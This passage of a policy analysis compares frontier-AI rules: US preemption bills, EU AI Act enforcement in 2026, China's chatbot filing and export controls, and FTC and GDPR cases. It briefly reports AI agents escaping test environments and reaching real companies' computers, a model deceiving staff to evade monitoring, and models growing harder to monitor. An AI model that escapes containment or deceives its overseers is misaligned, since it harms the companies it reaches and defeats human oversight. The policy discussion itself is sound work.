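Only Congress can override state laws, which the order could not do. The first serious text to attempt this was the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), the June discussion draft by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan that preceded the FRONTIER Act. It would have barred states for three years from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model." Development meant what a developer does before deployment, including training, fine-tuning, and deciding whether a model is safe enough to release. States could still have applied general laws, such as those on fraud, and regulated how people use a model after its release.

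The line between development and use is hard to draw. A state law forbidding chatbots to discuss suicide methods with children would regulate use, but a company might be able to comply only by changing how it trains the model. Bullock expects courts to look at a law's effect as well as its wording, as the Supreme Court did when it struck down a California ban on selling meat from pigs too sick to walk. The ban applied to sales, but in effect it controlled how slaughterhouses operated, which federal law reserved to the federal government. On this reading, the draft would probably have overridden parts of a Texas law against AI made to produce child sexual abuse material, and perhaps several states' rules on chatbots for children.

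Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, is narrower. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, states could not impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. Laws that protect minors, general laws, and rules on the use of AI would stay. Whistleblower protection is not among the three areas, so California's protections would probably survive and partly make up for the lack of any in the federal bill.

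The word "new" could be read two ways. If it means laws passed after the act, the clause would not override SB 53, which already exists. But the summary lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the kind of laws the clause targets, so the sponsors probably mean any duty beyond those in the federal act. Congress could remove the doubt by naming the three laws in the clause.

In November 2026 Trahan proposed a third design, in which federal law would set a minimum, often called a floor, and states could keep or add stricter rules. The two earlier designs set a ceiling in the areas they cover.

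California's SB 53 requires a developer to file a report within 15 days of discovering that a model has been deceiving the developer's staff to escape monitoring, in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely.

| Design | Discovery before the model's release | Discovery after release |
|---|---|---|
| June draft | California probably could not require the report | California probably still could |
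| FRONTIER Act, section 9 | Federal report within 72 hours; California's duty probably falls | The same |
| Trahan's November version | California's duty survives only where it is stricter than the federal one | The same |

The June draft has the strangest result, because California would lose its right to a report during training and testing, when the summer's accidents happened. If a company kept fine-tuning a model already on sale, the model would be both in training, where California loses that right, and on the market, where it keeps it.

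On this duty, the FRONTIER Act would be an improvement for people who want strict rules. It sets a deadline of 72 hours, compared with California's 15 days, and state attorneys general could sue for the federal fines. These people would lose out if California later wanted to require a report within 24 hours of every incident, or to have developers publish the reports, because Section 9 would probably forbid both. The November design would allow them, but it would not help preserve California's existing 15-day deadline, which is weaker than the federal one.

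### A patchwork of rules or none at all

Supporters of an override worry mostly about the number of state rules. In testimony for the hearing *AI at a Crossroads*, Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute counted more than 1,000 AI bills pending nationwide, including over 130 in New York. He argued that California and New York should not set AI policy for everyone. Voters in Ohio use models subject to California's law but have no say in California's elections. Representative Scott Peters, a California Democrat who sponsors the FRONTIER Act, also prefers uniform standards to a "fifty-state" patchwork, as quoted in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Congressman Jay Obernolte's office.

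The figure of 1,000 bills says little about frontier developers, however. Most bills never pass, and many of those that do are about chatbots for children, hiring software or other uses of AI. Only three states have frontier laws, and these overlap so much that one good safety framework could satisfy them all. For incident reports, a developer can simply work to the shortest deadline. Even if ten states each demanded a separate audit at $5 million, the bill would be small for a company of Anthropic's size:

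10 × $5 million = $50 million, or about six and a half hours of revenue

Few people can audit a frontier model, which is a better argument against requiring ten audits than their price. States could also impose conflicting requirements. One might require developers to publish a test that another requires them to keep secret for security reasons, and a company couldn't obey both.

California has already dealt with some of the duplicate reporting. Under SB 53, its Office of Emergency Services can designate a federal reporting rule that is at least roughly equivalent to the state's, and developers that follow the federal rule then count as complying with California's. A company could then file one report in Washington without the federal government overriding state law, although California could still penalize it for breaking the federal rule. Illinois and New York could copy the arrangement.

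Bullock makes a stronger case for federal rules, based on what federal agencies can do rather than on the number of state laws. The Commerce Department can write detailed regulations, license auditors and draw on classified knowledge, while state agencies mostly can't. The department could set a minimum standard for safety frameworks, which xAI's framework would fail. Bullock would accept an override that replaced state laws on catastrophic risk with federal laws on the same subjects. But he opposed the June draft because it also covered laws that states haven't written yet, and nobody knows what the models of 2028 will be able to do.

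Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, made the same objection in Roll Call, calling the override a "generational mistake" that would set a maximum for regulation instead of a minimum. States have been able to respond within a year or two of a new danger, whereas Congress has passed no law on frontier AI. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act and it proved inadequate, supporters of a stronger law would again need 60 votes in the Senate, and the states could no longer step in.

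The narrower clause has divided the critics. Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group that opposed the override in the June draft, now backs the FRONTIER Act because states would keep their authority over child safety, privacy and consumer protection, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan. Americans for Responsible Innovation still objects to the override. Jung (2026) argues in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* that no override will pass without a bipartisan deal, and the November elections have made that even more likely to be true.

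The public will gain more from a deal if the federal rules work. Those under the FRONTIER Act could be slow to arrive, and an administration that dislikes them could enforce them half-heartedly. The sponsors would let state attorneys general enforce the federal law too, so that Washington is not a "single point of failure," in the words of the *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026) on the June draft. This could help with weak enforcement, but states cannot enforce regulations that nobody has written. Congress could deal with the delay by keeping each state duty in force until the federal duty that replaces it takes effect.

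## Binding rules in the European Union and China

American developers already have to obey a law on frontier models in Europe, though Congress has not passed one. Under Article 2, the European Union's AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026, a law firm's marked-up copy of the amended text). China has had binding rules for chatbots since 2023. Chinese officials examine a chatbot before the public can use it, while European officials mostly collect evidence about a model and step in if its developer doesn't comply.

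### A model's path through the AI Act

Suppose a company in San Francisco plans a training run of 10^26 operations and wants to sell the model in France. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations has "systemic risk," meaning roughly that its abilities could cause serious harm across the EU. The company must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive arm, within two weeks of learning that the model will exceed this threshold, but it can start training without waiting for a reply.

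The Commission can also put a smaller model under the same rules. It can do so, for example, after a simple majority of its Scientific Panel of independent experts approves an alert, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*.

According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), the basic duties of every provider of a general-purpose model are to keep technical documentation, give information to businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. In January 2026, before the Commission could enforce the last of these duties, Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data* found that leading commercial developers had given only broad descriptions, while Hugging Face had published a detailed summary.

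Developers of models with systemic risk have heavier duties. They must test each model (including by attacking it as an adversary would), assess and reduce its risks, protect it from theft, and report serious incidents. The Act gives little detail on how to do these things. The detail is in a Code of Practice that independent experts drafted for the Commission and finished in July 2025.

The Code's chapter on safety names four dangers that a developer must always examine: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. The developer decides beforehand how much of each risk it will accept, as companies did under the Seoul commitments. Before releasing a model, it normally sends a report on its tests and safeguards to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The office doesn't have to approve the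 report, but it can now demand an explanation and order changes.

The Code also sets deadlines for a first incident report. A company has two days if its model may have contributed to a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious damage to health, property or the environment. The five-day deadline would probably apply to the break-in at Hugging Face. As in the FRONTIER Act, the reporting period starts only when the company knows its model was involved.

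Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI are among the Code's signatories, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign in July 2025, arguing that the Code went beyond the Act and created legal uncertainty. A company that refuses must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it complies.

### The Commission's powers since August 2026

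Developers have had these duties since August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. Officials still lacked these enforcement powers when they wanted to examine Claude Mythos Preview. According to IAPP, OpenAI had offered the Commission access to a new model of its own, while Anthropic declined an invitation to discuss Mythos with members of the European Parliament and the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because of the short notice. A Commission spokesperson said the EU would ensure access, if needed, once the powers took effect in August.

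Under the AI Act, the European Commission can now demand information, examine a model, require a developer to reduce a risk, and have the model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission calls technical talks with companies the "first tool of choice" and keeps its formal powers for cases where talks are not enough.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on August 10, lets officials ask for every kind of access that the developer's own employees have, including access to the model weights, the source code and the computers that run the model. Officials can also make the developer switch off any logging that would show what they tested, which keeps the test questions secret. Outside experts may do the work, but the Commission must first consider any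 contracts they have had with the developer in the past 12 months.

The same regulation contains a European version of the emergency order. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings, based only on a preliminary finding that the developer has broken the Act. This power would not seem to cover a dangerous model whose developer had obeyed every rule. In practice the gap is probably small, because the Act requires developers to reduce systemic risks, and a model that is about to cause a disaster is good evidence that its developer has failed to do so.

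A fine takes longer. The Commission has to send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The maximum is 3% of the company's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with $50 billion in revenue:

0.03 × $50 billion = $1.5 billion

California's maximum penalty is far lower, at $1 million per violation. The €15 million alternative matters for smaller developers because it exceeds 3% of revenue for any company that earns less than €500 million. A startup with €100 million in revenue could in theory be fined 15% of that.

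For AI systems, as opposed to the underlying models, a 2026 amendment added daily penalties. An example is a chatbot that a developer builds on its own model. A company that resists an inspection or ignores an order about such a system may have to pay up to 5% of its average daily revenue for every day it holds out:

0.05 × ($50 billion ÷ 365) ≈ $6.8 million a day

That is in the same range as the $10 million a day that the FRONTIER Act would impose for defying an emergency order, although only the European penalty grows with the size of the company.

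The AI Office may have too few staff to use these powers. Before the powers took effect, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies, which would bring the safety staff to at most 78. Pour Demain, a think tank whose report Lawfare cites, recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

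### Which deadlines moved

The EU postponed parts of the AI Act in July 2026 through a package of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus (European Union, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026). The delays apply to "high-risk" uses of AI, such as software that ranks job applicants, but not to the rules for frontier developers.

| Rule | Original date | Date now |
|---|---|---|
| Duties of general-purpose model providers | August 2, 2025 | Unchanged |
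| Commission's power to enforce those duties | August 2, 2026 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI content, for systems already on sale | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2026 |
| Ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without consent, or of children | None | December 2, 2026 |

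The Omnibus attributes a compliance burden "heavier than expected" to late technical standards and slow national governments. This admission gives critics of the Act fair support, but it concerns hiring software and medical devices rather than frontier models. Frontier developers do benefit from an older concession, which gives them until August 2, 2027, to bring models that were on the market before August 2, 2025, into compliance.

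### The first enforcement cases

The Act faced its first test before the Commission's powers took effect. On July 31, two days before that happened, officials were already in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's break-ins, Foo reported for Reuters in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Both companies had told the Commission about the incidents before the public learned of them.

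The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received one, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). Mätzler, a lawyer who represents such companies, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that supervision had been very cooperative until August, but that the office now expected finished documents. Developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* points out that a company can be fined for refusing to answer even if it has done nothing else wrong.

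By September the Commission was talking about harsher measures. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was high time for the developers to "get their house in order" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission had never before publicly raised the possibility of a recall in connection with actual incidents.

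In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Both had voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office found insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, did not name the companies but said the office had asked about security, outside evaluation, how developers monitor the use of their models, and whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

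The Commission may have no legal basis to act on the break-ins, which happened during tests. The Act exempts research, testing and development on a model before its release, and Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers think this exemption covers the tests.

The Commission has at least three possible replies. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and the agents reached real companies' computers, although nobody had planned that. The exemption also helps a developer less if the model was already on sale during the test. And even if the law protects the test, a company that sells the model in Europe afterward must show how it has reduced the danger the test revealed. The last reply seems the strongest, because it doesn't depend on what counts as a test. It would let the Commission act on what an accident revealed, but perhaps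 not punish the company for the accident.

In November the Commission asked both companies for more information. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. By early December the Commission had not announced a fine or a withdrawal under the Act's rules for general-purpose models. Its best-known formal case about generative AI is the January 2026 investigation of X over sexual images made with the Grok chatbot. That case was brought under the Digital Services Act, a separate law on online platforms, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

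Some campaigners think the Commission relies too much on what companies report. In an open letter that Uuk summarizes, three European organizations and researchers including Stuart Russell asked it to independently check developers' statements about computing power and test results. The criticism is sound, since a developer that understated its training computation could avoid the strict rules altogether. But the Commission has had the power to check for only four months, and a small office will need time to review 30 sets of answers.

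### A chatbot's path through Chinese review

Chinese regulators scrutinize new public chatbots most closely before launch. Under the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 15, 2023, a service that could influence public opinion or mobilize people must pass a security assessment and file with the authorities. Officials treat almost any chatbot for the general public as such a service.

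The company first assesses itself or hires someone else to do it. A technical standard from February 2024 set out the method until a national standard on the same subject replaced it in November 2025. The 2024 standard lists 31 risks in five groups. The first group is content that violates "core socialist values," such as calls to overthrow the state. The others are discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, violations of other people's rights, and answers too unreliable for sensitive uses such as medicine.

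The company then tests the chatbot with prepared questions. From a bank of at least 2,000, it draws 1,000 or more, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. It also draws at least 300 questions that the chatbot should refuse and 300 that it should answer. For samples of exactly that size:

- it must refuse at least 0.95 × 300 = 285 of the forbidden questions
- it may refuse at most 0.05 × 300 = 15 of the permitted ones

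The second limit is there to stop a chatbot from passing by refusing everything. Some of the permitted questions are about politics and history, so the company can't block those subjects entirely. It has to train the chatbot to give answers that officials will accept.

A company applies to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator. The office examines the chatbot and passes the file to Beijing. The process is officially called filing, but it is a licensing system, because the company can't launch until the CAC accepts the filing. The company must also display its filing number. A business that builds an app on someone else's approved model only has to register with the local office.

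The CAC counted 302 filed services at the end of 2024, 238 of them added that year, plus 105 apps with the local registration. By the end of March 2025, the number of filed services had risen to 346. The review has therefore not generally kept products off the market, but these totals do not include the companies that gave up or measure how much the approved chatbots had to change.

After launch, the company must stop illegal content when it finds it, retrain the model if necessary and report to the authorities, who can suspend the service. Since September 1, 2025, it must also put two labels on what its model produces. One must be visible or audible, such as a line of text on a video. The other is in the file's metadata and identifies the company. Social media platforms must check for the metadata label and warn users if it is there. A user can ask for a copy without the visible or audible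 label, but the company must then keep a record for at least six months.

Europe later introduced a similar duty to mark AI content. When the duty began in August 2026, more than 180 organizations had signed a voluntary code on how to carry it out, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

### What the Chinese rules leave free

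The Interim Measures apply only to services for the public in mainland China. A company can train a model of any size, use it internally, or sell it only to foreigners without filing under them. The measures set no compute threshold and do not require companies to announce training runs. If agents from a Chinese laboratory escaped from a test, as OpenAI's did, the measures would not apply, though laws against hacking would.

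China's rules were written mainly to control what people read. Under the 2024 standard, companies are supposed to pay attention to models that might deceive people, copy themselves, or help make biological and chemical weapons, but the standard sets no test for those dangers. A chatbot could meet all the numerical limits above and still be very good at breaking into computers. The rules also protect people against fraud, discrimination and misuse of personal data, but they give officials much clearer instructions for stopping politically embarrassing answers than for stopping dangerous abilities.

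### The proposed export controls

On October 16, 2026, two Chinese ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's list of controlled exports. Chan (2026) reports in *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports* that 23 of these are in AI, ranging from advanced large models to agents. TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* (2026) reported in July that the commerce ministry had consulted AI and chip companies over the summer.

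Technologies on the list are either prohibited from export or restricted, which means that exporting them requires a license. The draft would add 14 prohibited technologies and 26 restricted ones across all fields. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), from the state newspaper Global Times, gives examples of what would be prohibited, including the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data and of agents that serve national defense or critical information infrastructure.

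The draft distinguishes using a model from transferring it. It excludes access through a website or programming interface, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), so a business in Frankfurt could keep using a Chinese model that way. If the Chinese developer installed a model containing restricted technology on servers in Frankfurt, that would count as an export. The US Commerce Department took the opposite view in its June order against Anthropic, so China's version avoids that order's main legal weakness.

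The draft would exempt technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers, and it would simplify licensing for new open-source exports. Even under simpler licensing, officials could hold back a release, which could matter a great deal to companies such as DeepSeek, whose influence abroad comes largely from weights that anyone can download. Nothing in the draft suggests that officials plan to do this often.

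The commerce ministry calls the revision routine and not directed at any country, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026). A consultant cited in China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026) stresses that an export control is usually not a ban. The public could comment until November 15, after which the ministries are to publish a final list. One part took effect earlier, on October 16, and requires companies to register some transfers in advance, according to EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026).

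### What each system can stop, and when

| Stage | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Developer gives notice above 10^25 operations; no permission needed | No notice or permission under the chatbot rules |
| Tests and internal use | Disputed for tests before release; some internal use counts | Outside the chatbot rules |
| Public launch | No approval needed, but the Commission can block a model in an urgent case | Officials can refuse the filing |
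| After launch | Restriction, withdrawal or recall; fines of up to 3% of revenue | Orders to remove content and retrain; suspension of the service |
| Transfer abroad | No special rule in the Act | Ban or license for some technologies, if the draft takes effect |

China can prevent a launch more reliably, because a chatbot there must stay offline until officials approve it, while a model in Europe can go on sale unless officials intervene. Europe is better equipped to check for dangerous abilities. Its officials can demand a model's weights and test for the specific harms that worry them, whereas Chinese reviewers mostly read a chatbot's answers.

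Neither system would clearly have prevented the break-ins of 2026. The Chinese rules don't apply that early, and the European ones might have helped only if the companies had tightened their test environments to satisfy the Code. European officials could at least demand an explanation afterward, while American officials had no such power under any federal AI statute.

The United Kingdom has tried to learn about frontier models without binding their developers. In 2023 it set up what is now the AI Security Institute, which examines models by agreement with the companies, sometimes before release. The government promised in 2024 to legislate for the most powerful models, but the country still has no frontier AI statute. The institute has expertise, and companies have reasons to cooperate because its testers find flaws they have missed. But it cannot insist on access or stop a release if the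 tests go badly. Combining British testers with the European Union's legal powers would be stronger than either alone, and the AI Office's current hiring suggests that the EU recognises it lacks testers.

### Whether strict rules move development elsewhere

Moving abroad would do little to free a developer from the AI Act, although opponents of such laws often predict that developers will leave. The Act's duties apply to any developer that sells a model in the EU, so a laboratory that moved from Paris to San Francisco would have the same duties unless it gave up its European customers. Even the duty to have a copyright policy applies wherever the model was trained. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code rather than give up those customers.

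The EU's AI Act cannot explain why most frontier developers are American or Chinese, because those developers were ahead before it existed. Chinese developers have stayed competitive under China's licensing, but they had a large home market that foreign rivals could not easily enter, so their success doesn't prove that licensing is harmless.

A more defensible claim is that rules delay products. Google kept its Bard chatbot out of the EU for several months in 2023 after the Irish privacy regulator raised questions. Apple's AI features reached European iPhones about five months after American ones, and Apple blamed a competition law. In 2024 Meta withheld models that process images from the EU, citing unpredictable regulation. All three cases came before the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began, so they are evidence about European regulation in general rather than about this law.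 Good figures on what the Act costs a frontier developer are hard to find.

European companies have the strongest complaint about the EU's rules. An American developer can launch at home and enter Europe later or not at all. Mistral cannot skip its home market in Europe as easily, and it has fewer lawyers to handle compliance. Relief for smaller companies would address this complaint better than weaker rules for everyone. The Omnibus extends some of this relief to medium-sized firms, though mostly for high-risk systems.

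The EU would also like other governments to adopt similar rules, which would give developers less to gain by moving elsewhere. It renewed its push for a global pact after the American midterms, according to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarizes. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen saw a chance to discuss one with the new Congress, but expected it to take time.

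## Using existing law against fraud and privacy violations

Authorities can act against an AI company without an AI statute, because every business has to obey laws against fraud, deceptive advertising and misuse of personal data. Officials in the United States and Europe have done so for years. These laws have no compute threshold, so they cover small models as well as frontier ones. But they deal mainly with what a company tells its customers and what it does with personal data, so they are poorly suited to a model that is dangerous in itself.

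### How much fraud involves AI

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center collects reports from victims of online crime. Reported losses reached $20.877 billion in 2025, up 26% in a year, according to the marketing news site PPC Land. Americans over 60 lost about $7.7 billion of that, as HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025* reports. The center counted AI separately for the first time and attributed $893 million to schemes in which the complaint mentioned it:

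$893 million ÷ $20,877 million ≈ 4.3%

The 22,364 AI-related complaints were only 2.2% of the total, but their average loss was about $40,000, roughly twice the average for all complaints. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports that $632 million was lost to investment scams, which is over two-thirds of the AI-related losses.

The FBI warned that the AI figures could be too low. Victims who don't realize that a voice was cloned, for example, will not report that the scam used AI. The figures may also include some scams that used no AI, such as a fake investment fund that promised profits from an "AI trading bot." Some scams that did use AI might have succeeded without it. The 4.3% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how much fraud AI has caused. It is also the first such figure, so it can't show a trend.

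### Rules for the scammer and rules for the developer

A scammer who cheats people with messages written by a model commits wire fraud, just as if the scammer had typed them. The model's developer normally does not, because fraud requires intent and the developer does not know about the scheme.

In January 2024, thousands of New Hampshire voters got a phone call in which a clone of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the state's primary. The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates telephone networks, ruled in February that an AI-generated voice is an "artificial" voice under a 1991 law on automated calls. With few exceptions, callers therefore need the recipient's consent before they use one. Recipients can sue for $500 per unlawful call, or up to $1,500 if the violation was willful, so 10,000 calls could cost the caller at least $5 million.

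The commission fined the political consultant behind the Biden calls $6 million for falsifying the caller ID, not for using a cloned voice. A jury later acquitted him of state criminal charges. The ruling imposed no duty on the company whose software cloned the voice.

The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including realistic AI fakes. The maximum prison term is two years, or three if the victim is a child. Since May 19, 2026, social media sites and similar platforms have had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request. Free-speech groups object that a platform can be punished for leaving an image up but not for deleting a lawful one by mistake. The act doesn't require the makers of image generators to stop their products from creating the fakes, whereas the European ban that began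 to apply on December 2 covers the AI systems themselves.

In 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, tried to hold an AI company responsible for what its customers might do with its product. The company, Rytr, sold a writing service that could produce detailed product reviews from very little information. The FTC accused it of giving customers the means to deceive shoppers and barred it from selling the review feature. In December 2025, under new leadership, the agency set the order aside, partly because it considered the order a burden on AI innovation. A similar case against the developer of a general-purpose model is therefore unlikely for now, especially since such a model has far more honest uses than a review generator.

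| Law | Who has to obey it | What it requires of an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Wire fraud law | The scammer | Nothing, unless it knowingly takes part |
| 2024 robocall ruling | The caller | Nothing, unless it makes the calls |
| TAKE IT DOWN Act | People who publish the images, and platforms | Nothing, unless it publishes the images or runs a platform |
| Federal Trade Commission Act | Nearly all businesses | Honest claims and no unfair practices |
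| European privacy law | Anyone who decides how to use personal data | Lawful collection, accuracy and deletion on request |

### How an FTC case works

The FTC's main power over AI companies comes from a ban on unfair or deceptive practices. A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decisions, whether or not the company meant to mislead them. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial harm that customers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh.

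The FTC often begins an investigation with a civil investigative demand, a type of subpoena that can require documents, written answers and testimony. If a company refuses, the FTC has to ask a federal court to enforce the demand. The commissioners vote on whether to issue a complaint. Most companies then settle by accepting an order, which usually lasts 20 years. The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first violation of the ban on unfair or deceptive practices, but it can seek more than $50,000 for each violation of the order.

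Everalbum, a California company, ran a photo storage app called Ever. NBC News reported in 2019 that the company had used customers' photos to develop facial recognition software, which it offered to other businesses. In January 2021 the FTC alleged that Everalbum had told customers it would not apply face recognition to their photos unless they turned the feature on, when for most of them it was on from the start and they couldn't turn it off. The FTC also alleged that the company had kept the photos of people who closed their accounts, after promising to delete them.

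Everalbum settled without paying a fine. The order required it to delete the photos from closed accounts and any models it had developed with users' photos. This remedy, called model deletion, stops a company from keeping the most valuable product of data it had no right to use. By the time the order became final that May, the app had been closed for months and two years had passed since the news report.

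The FTC has used model deletion in other cases. In 2022 it required WW, formerly Weight Watchers, to destroy models built with data that a diet app had collected from children without their parents' permission. WW also paid $1.5 million, because the federal law on children's online privacy allows fines for a first violation. In 2023 the FTC required the drugstore chain Rite Aid to delete facial recognition models that had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters, and barred it for five years from using the technology for security.

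Model deletion would be a much harsher penalty for a frontier developer, and much harder to justify. Take a company that trained a model on 20 trillion tokens, including a million children's conversations of 2,000 tokens each, which it had collected unlawfully:

(1 million × 2,000) ÷ 20 trillion = 0.0001, or 0.01%

Everalbum's models depended heavily on its customers' photos, but this model would be almost as good without the conversations. A judge might well find it excessive to destroy the whole model, which would cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more. The FTC could instead order the company to delete the conversations and keep them out of its next model, but then the company would lose very little by breaking the law.

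### The 2026 investigation of Anthropic and OpenAI

The FTC began investigating AI companies in the summer of 2026, and the public learned of it at the end of September. The agency sent civil investigative demands to Anthropic and OpenAI on October 14, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026). In each demand, which is more than 50 pages long, the agency asks for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that a spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas and said they concerned possible consumer protection violations.

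Later that month the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, Axios reported. Anthropic said the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes in how it designs its models. The FTC had not announced a complaint against either company by early December. It had sent OpenAI a similar demand in 2023 over false statements about real people and a data leak, but no public case followed.

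The request for both marketing materials and incident records suggests that the FTC wants to compare what the companies told customers with what they knew. A broken safety promise is deceptive only if it was specific enough to be false and mattered to customers. OpenAI's statement that safety is "core to our mission" is probably too vague. If a company advertised that its agents could not leave a test environment after its engineers had watched them do so, the FTC would have a strong case.

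Companies can usually change a promise from then on if they do so openly, as Anthropic did when it dropped its commitment to pause. The September accord's promises are a harder case because the companies made them to the White House. If a company failed to hire an auditor by December 31 but told customers it had one, the false statement would be easier to challenge than the missed deadline. California's frontier law also forbids developers from making false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, even if no customer was misled.

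Companies are harder to punish for staying silent about problems. Axios reported in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents of problematic model behavior, while the public knew of dozens. No general rule requires a company to tell customers about every such incident, so the FTC would have to show that the company's silence made its other statements misleading. It could instead argue that weak test controls are unfair, but the unfairness rule requires actual or likely substantial harm, and most of the incidents investigated so far are not known to have caused real-world harm.

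### European privacy law and trained models

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, covers nearly any use of information about an identifiable person. It is better suited to restraining AI development than American consumer law in one respect, because it applies as soon as a company collects personal data, before there is a product to advertise. The maximum fine is 4% of worldwide annual revenue or €20 million, whichever is higher.

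A company needs a legal ground, called a lawful basis, for using personal data. Consent is one, but a developer can't ask everyone named on a billion web pages. Developers therefore mostly rely on "legitimate interests," which requires them to show that they have a lawful purpose, that they need the data for it, and that people's rights don't outweigh it. European regulators accepted in December 2024 that this could justify training in some cases, for example if people would reasonably expect the use and could easily object. Legitimate interests are not enough for sensitive data, such as information about health, religion or politics, which web scraping collects in large amounts.

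Personal data must also be accurate, and people can demand corrections. A clerk can correct a wrong birth date in a database, but a language model has only parameters and no such record to change. Its answers may also mix true and false details. When a Norwegian man with no criminal record asked ChatGPT about himself, it gave his real hometown but said he had murdered two of his sons. The Austrian privacy group noyb filed a complaint on his behalf in 2025.

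Deletion raises a similar problem. A developer can remove a page about someone from its training data, but the model has already learned from that page, and the developer can't reliably erase the page's effect without retraining. Most developers filter the model's answers instead. The information may still be in the model, and a filter that blocks a name also affects everyone else with that name.

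Regulators disagree about whether an AI model itself contains personal data. Hamburg's privacy authority argued in 2024 that it does not, because the parameters are not information about any particular person. On that view, people could demand changes to a chatbot's answers but not to the model. The joint board of European regulators decided later that year that it depends on how likely it is that someone could extract personal data from the model. That seems more sensible, since models sometimes repeat passages from their training data word for word, but it means experts have to test each model.

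### The Italian cases against ChatGPT

On March 30, 2023, Italy's privacy authority, the Garante, became the first Western regulator to block ChatGPT. It ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company cut off access in the country. Ten days earlier, a software bug had let some users see the titles of other people's conversations and some subscribers' payment details. The Garante found no legal ground for the mass collection of data for training, and it also objected to inaccurate answers and the lack of an age check.

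When ChatGPT returned on April 28, OpenAI had published a clearer explanation of how it used personal data, started asking users to confirm their age, and added a form for Europeans who did not want it to train on their data. It told the Garante that it could not yet correct false information about people, and offered to delete it instead. The block brought these improvements within a month, but OpenAI had already trained the existing model on Italians' data and could go on developing new ones in California.

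The question of the training data took much longer. In December 2024 the Garante announced a €15 million fine, mainly because OpenAI had trained ChatGPT without first identifying an adequate lawful basis and had not told people enough about it. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate, at nearly 20 times its Italian revenue in the period:

€15 million ÷ 20 = €750,000

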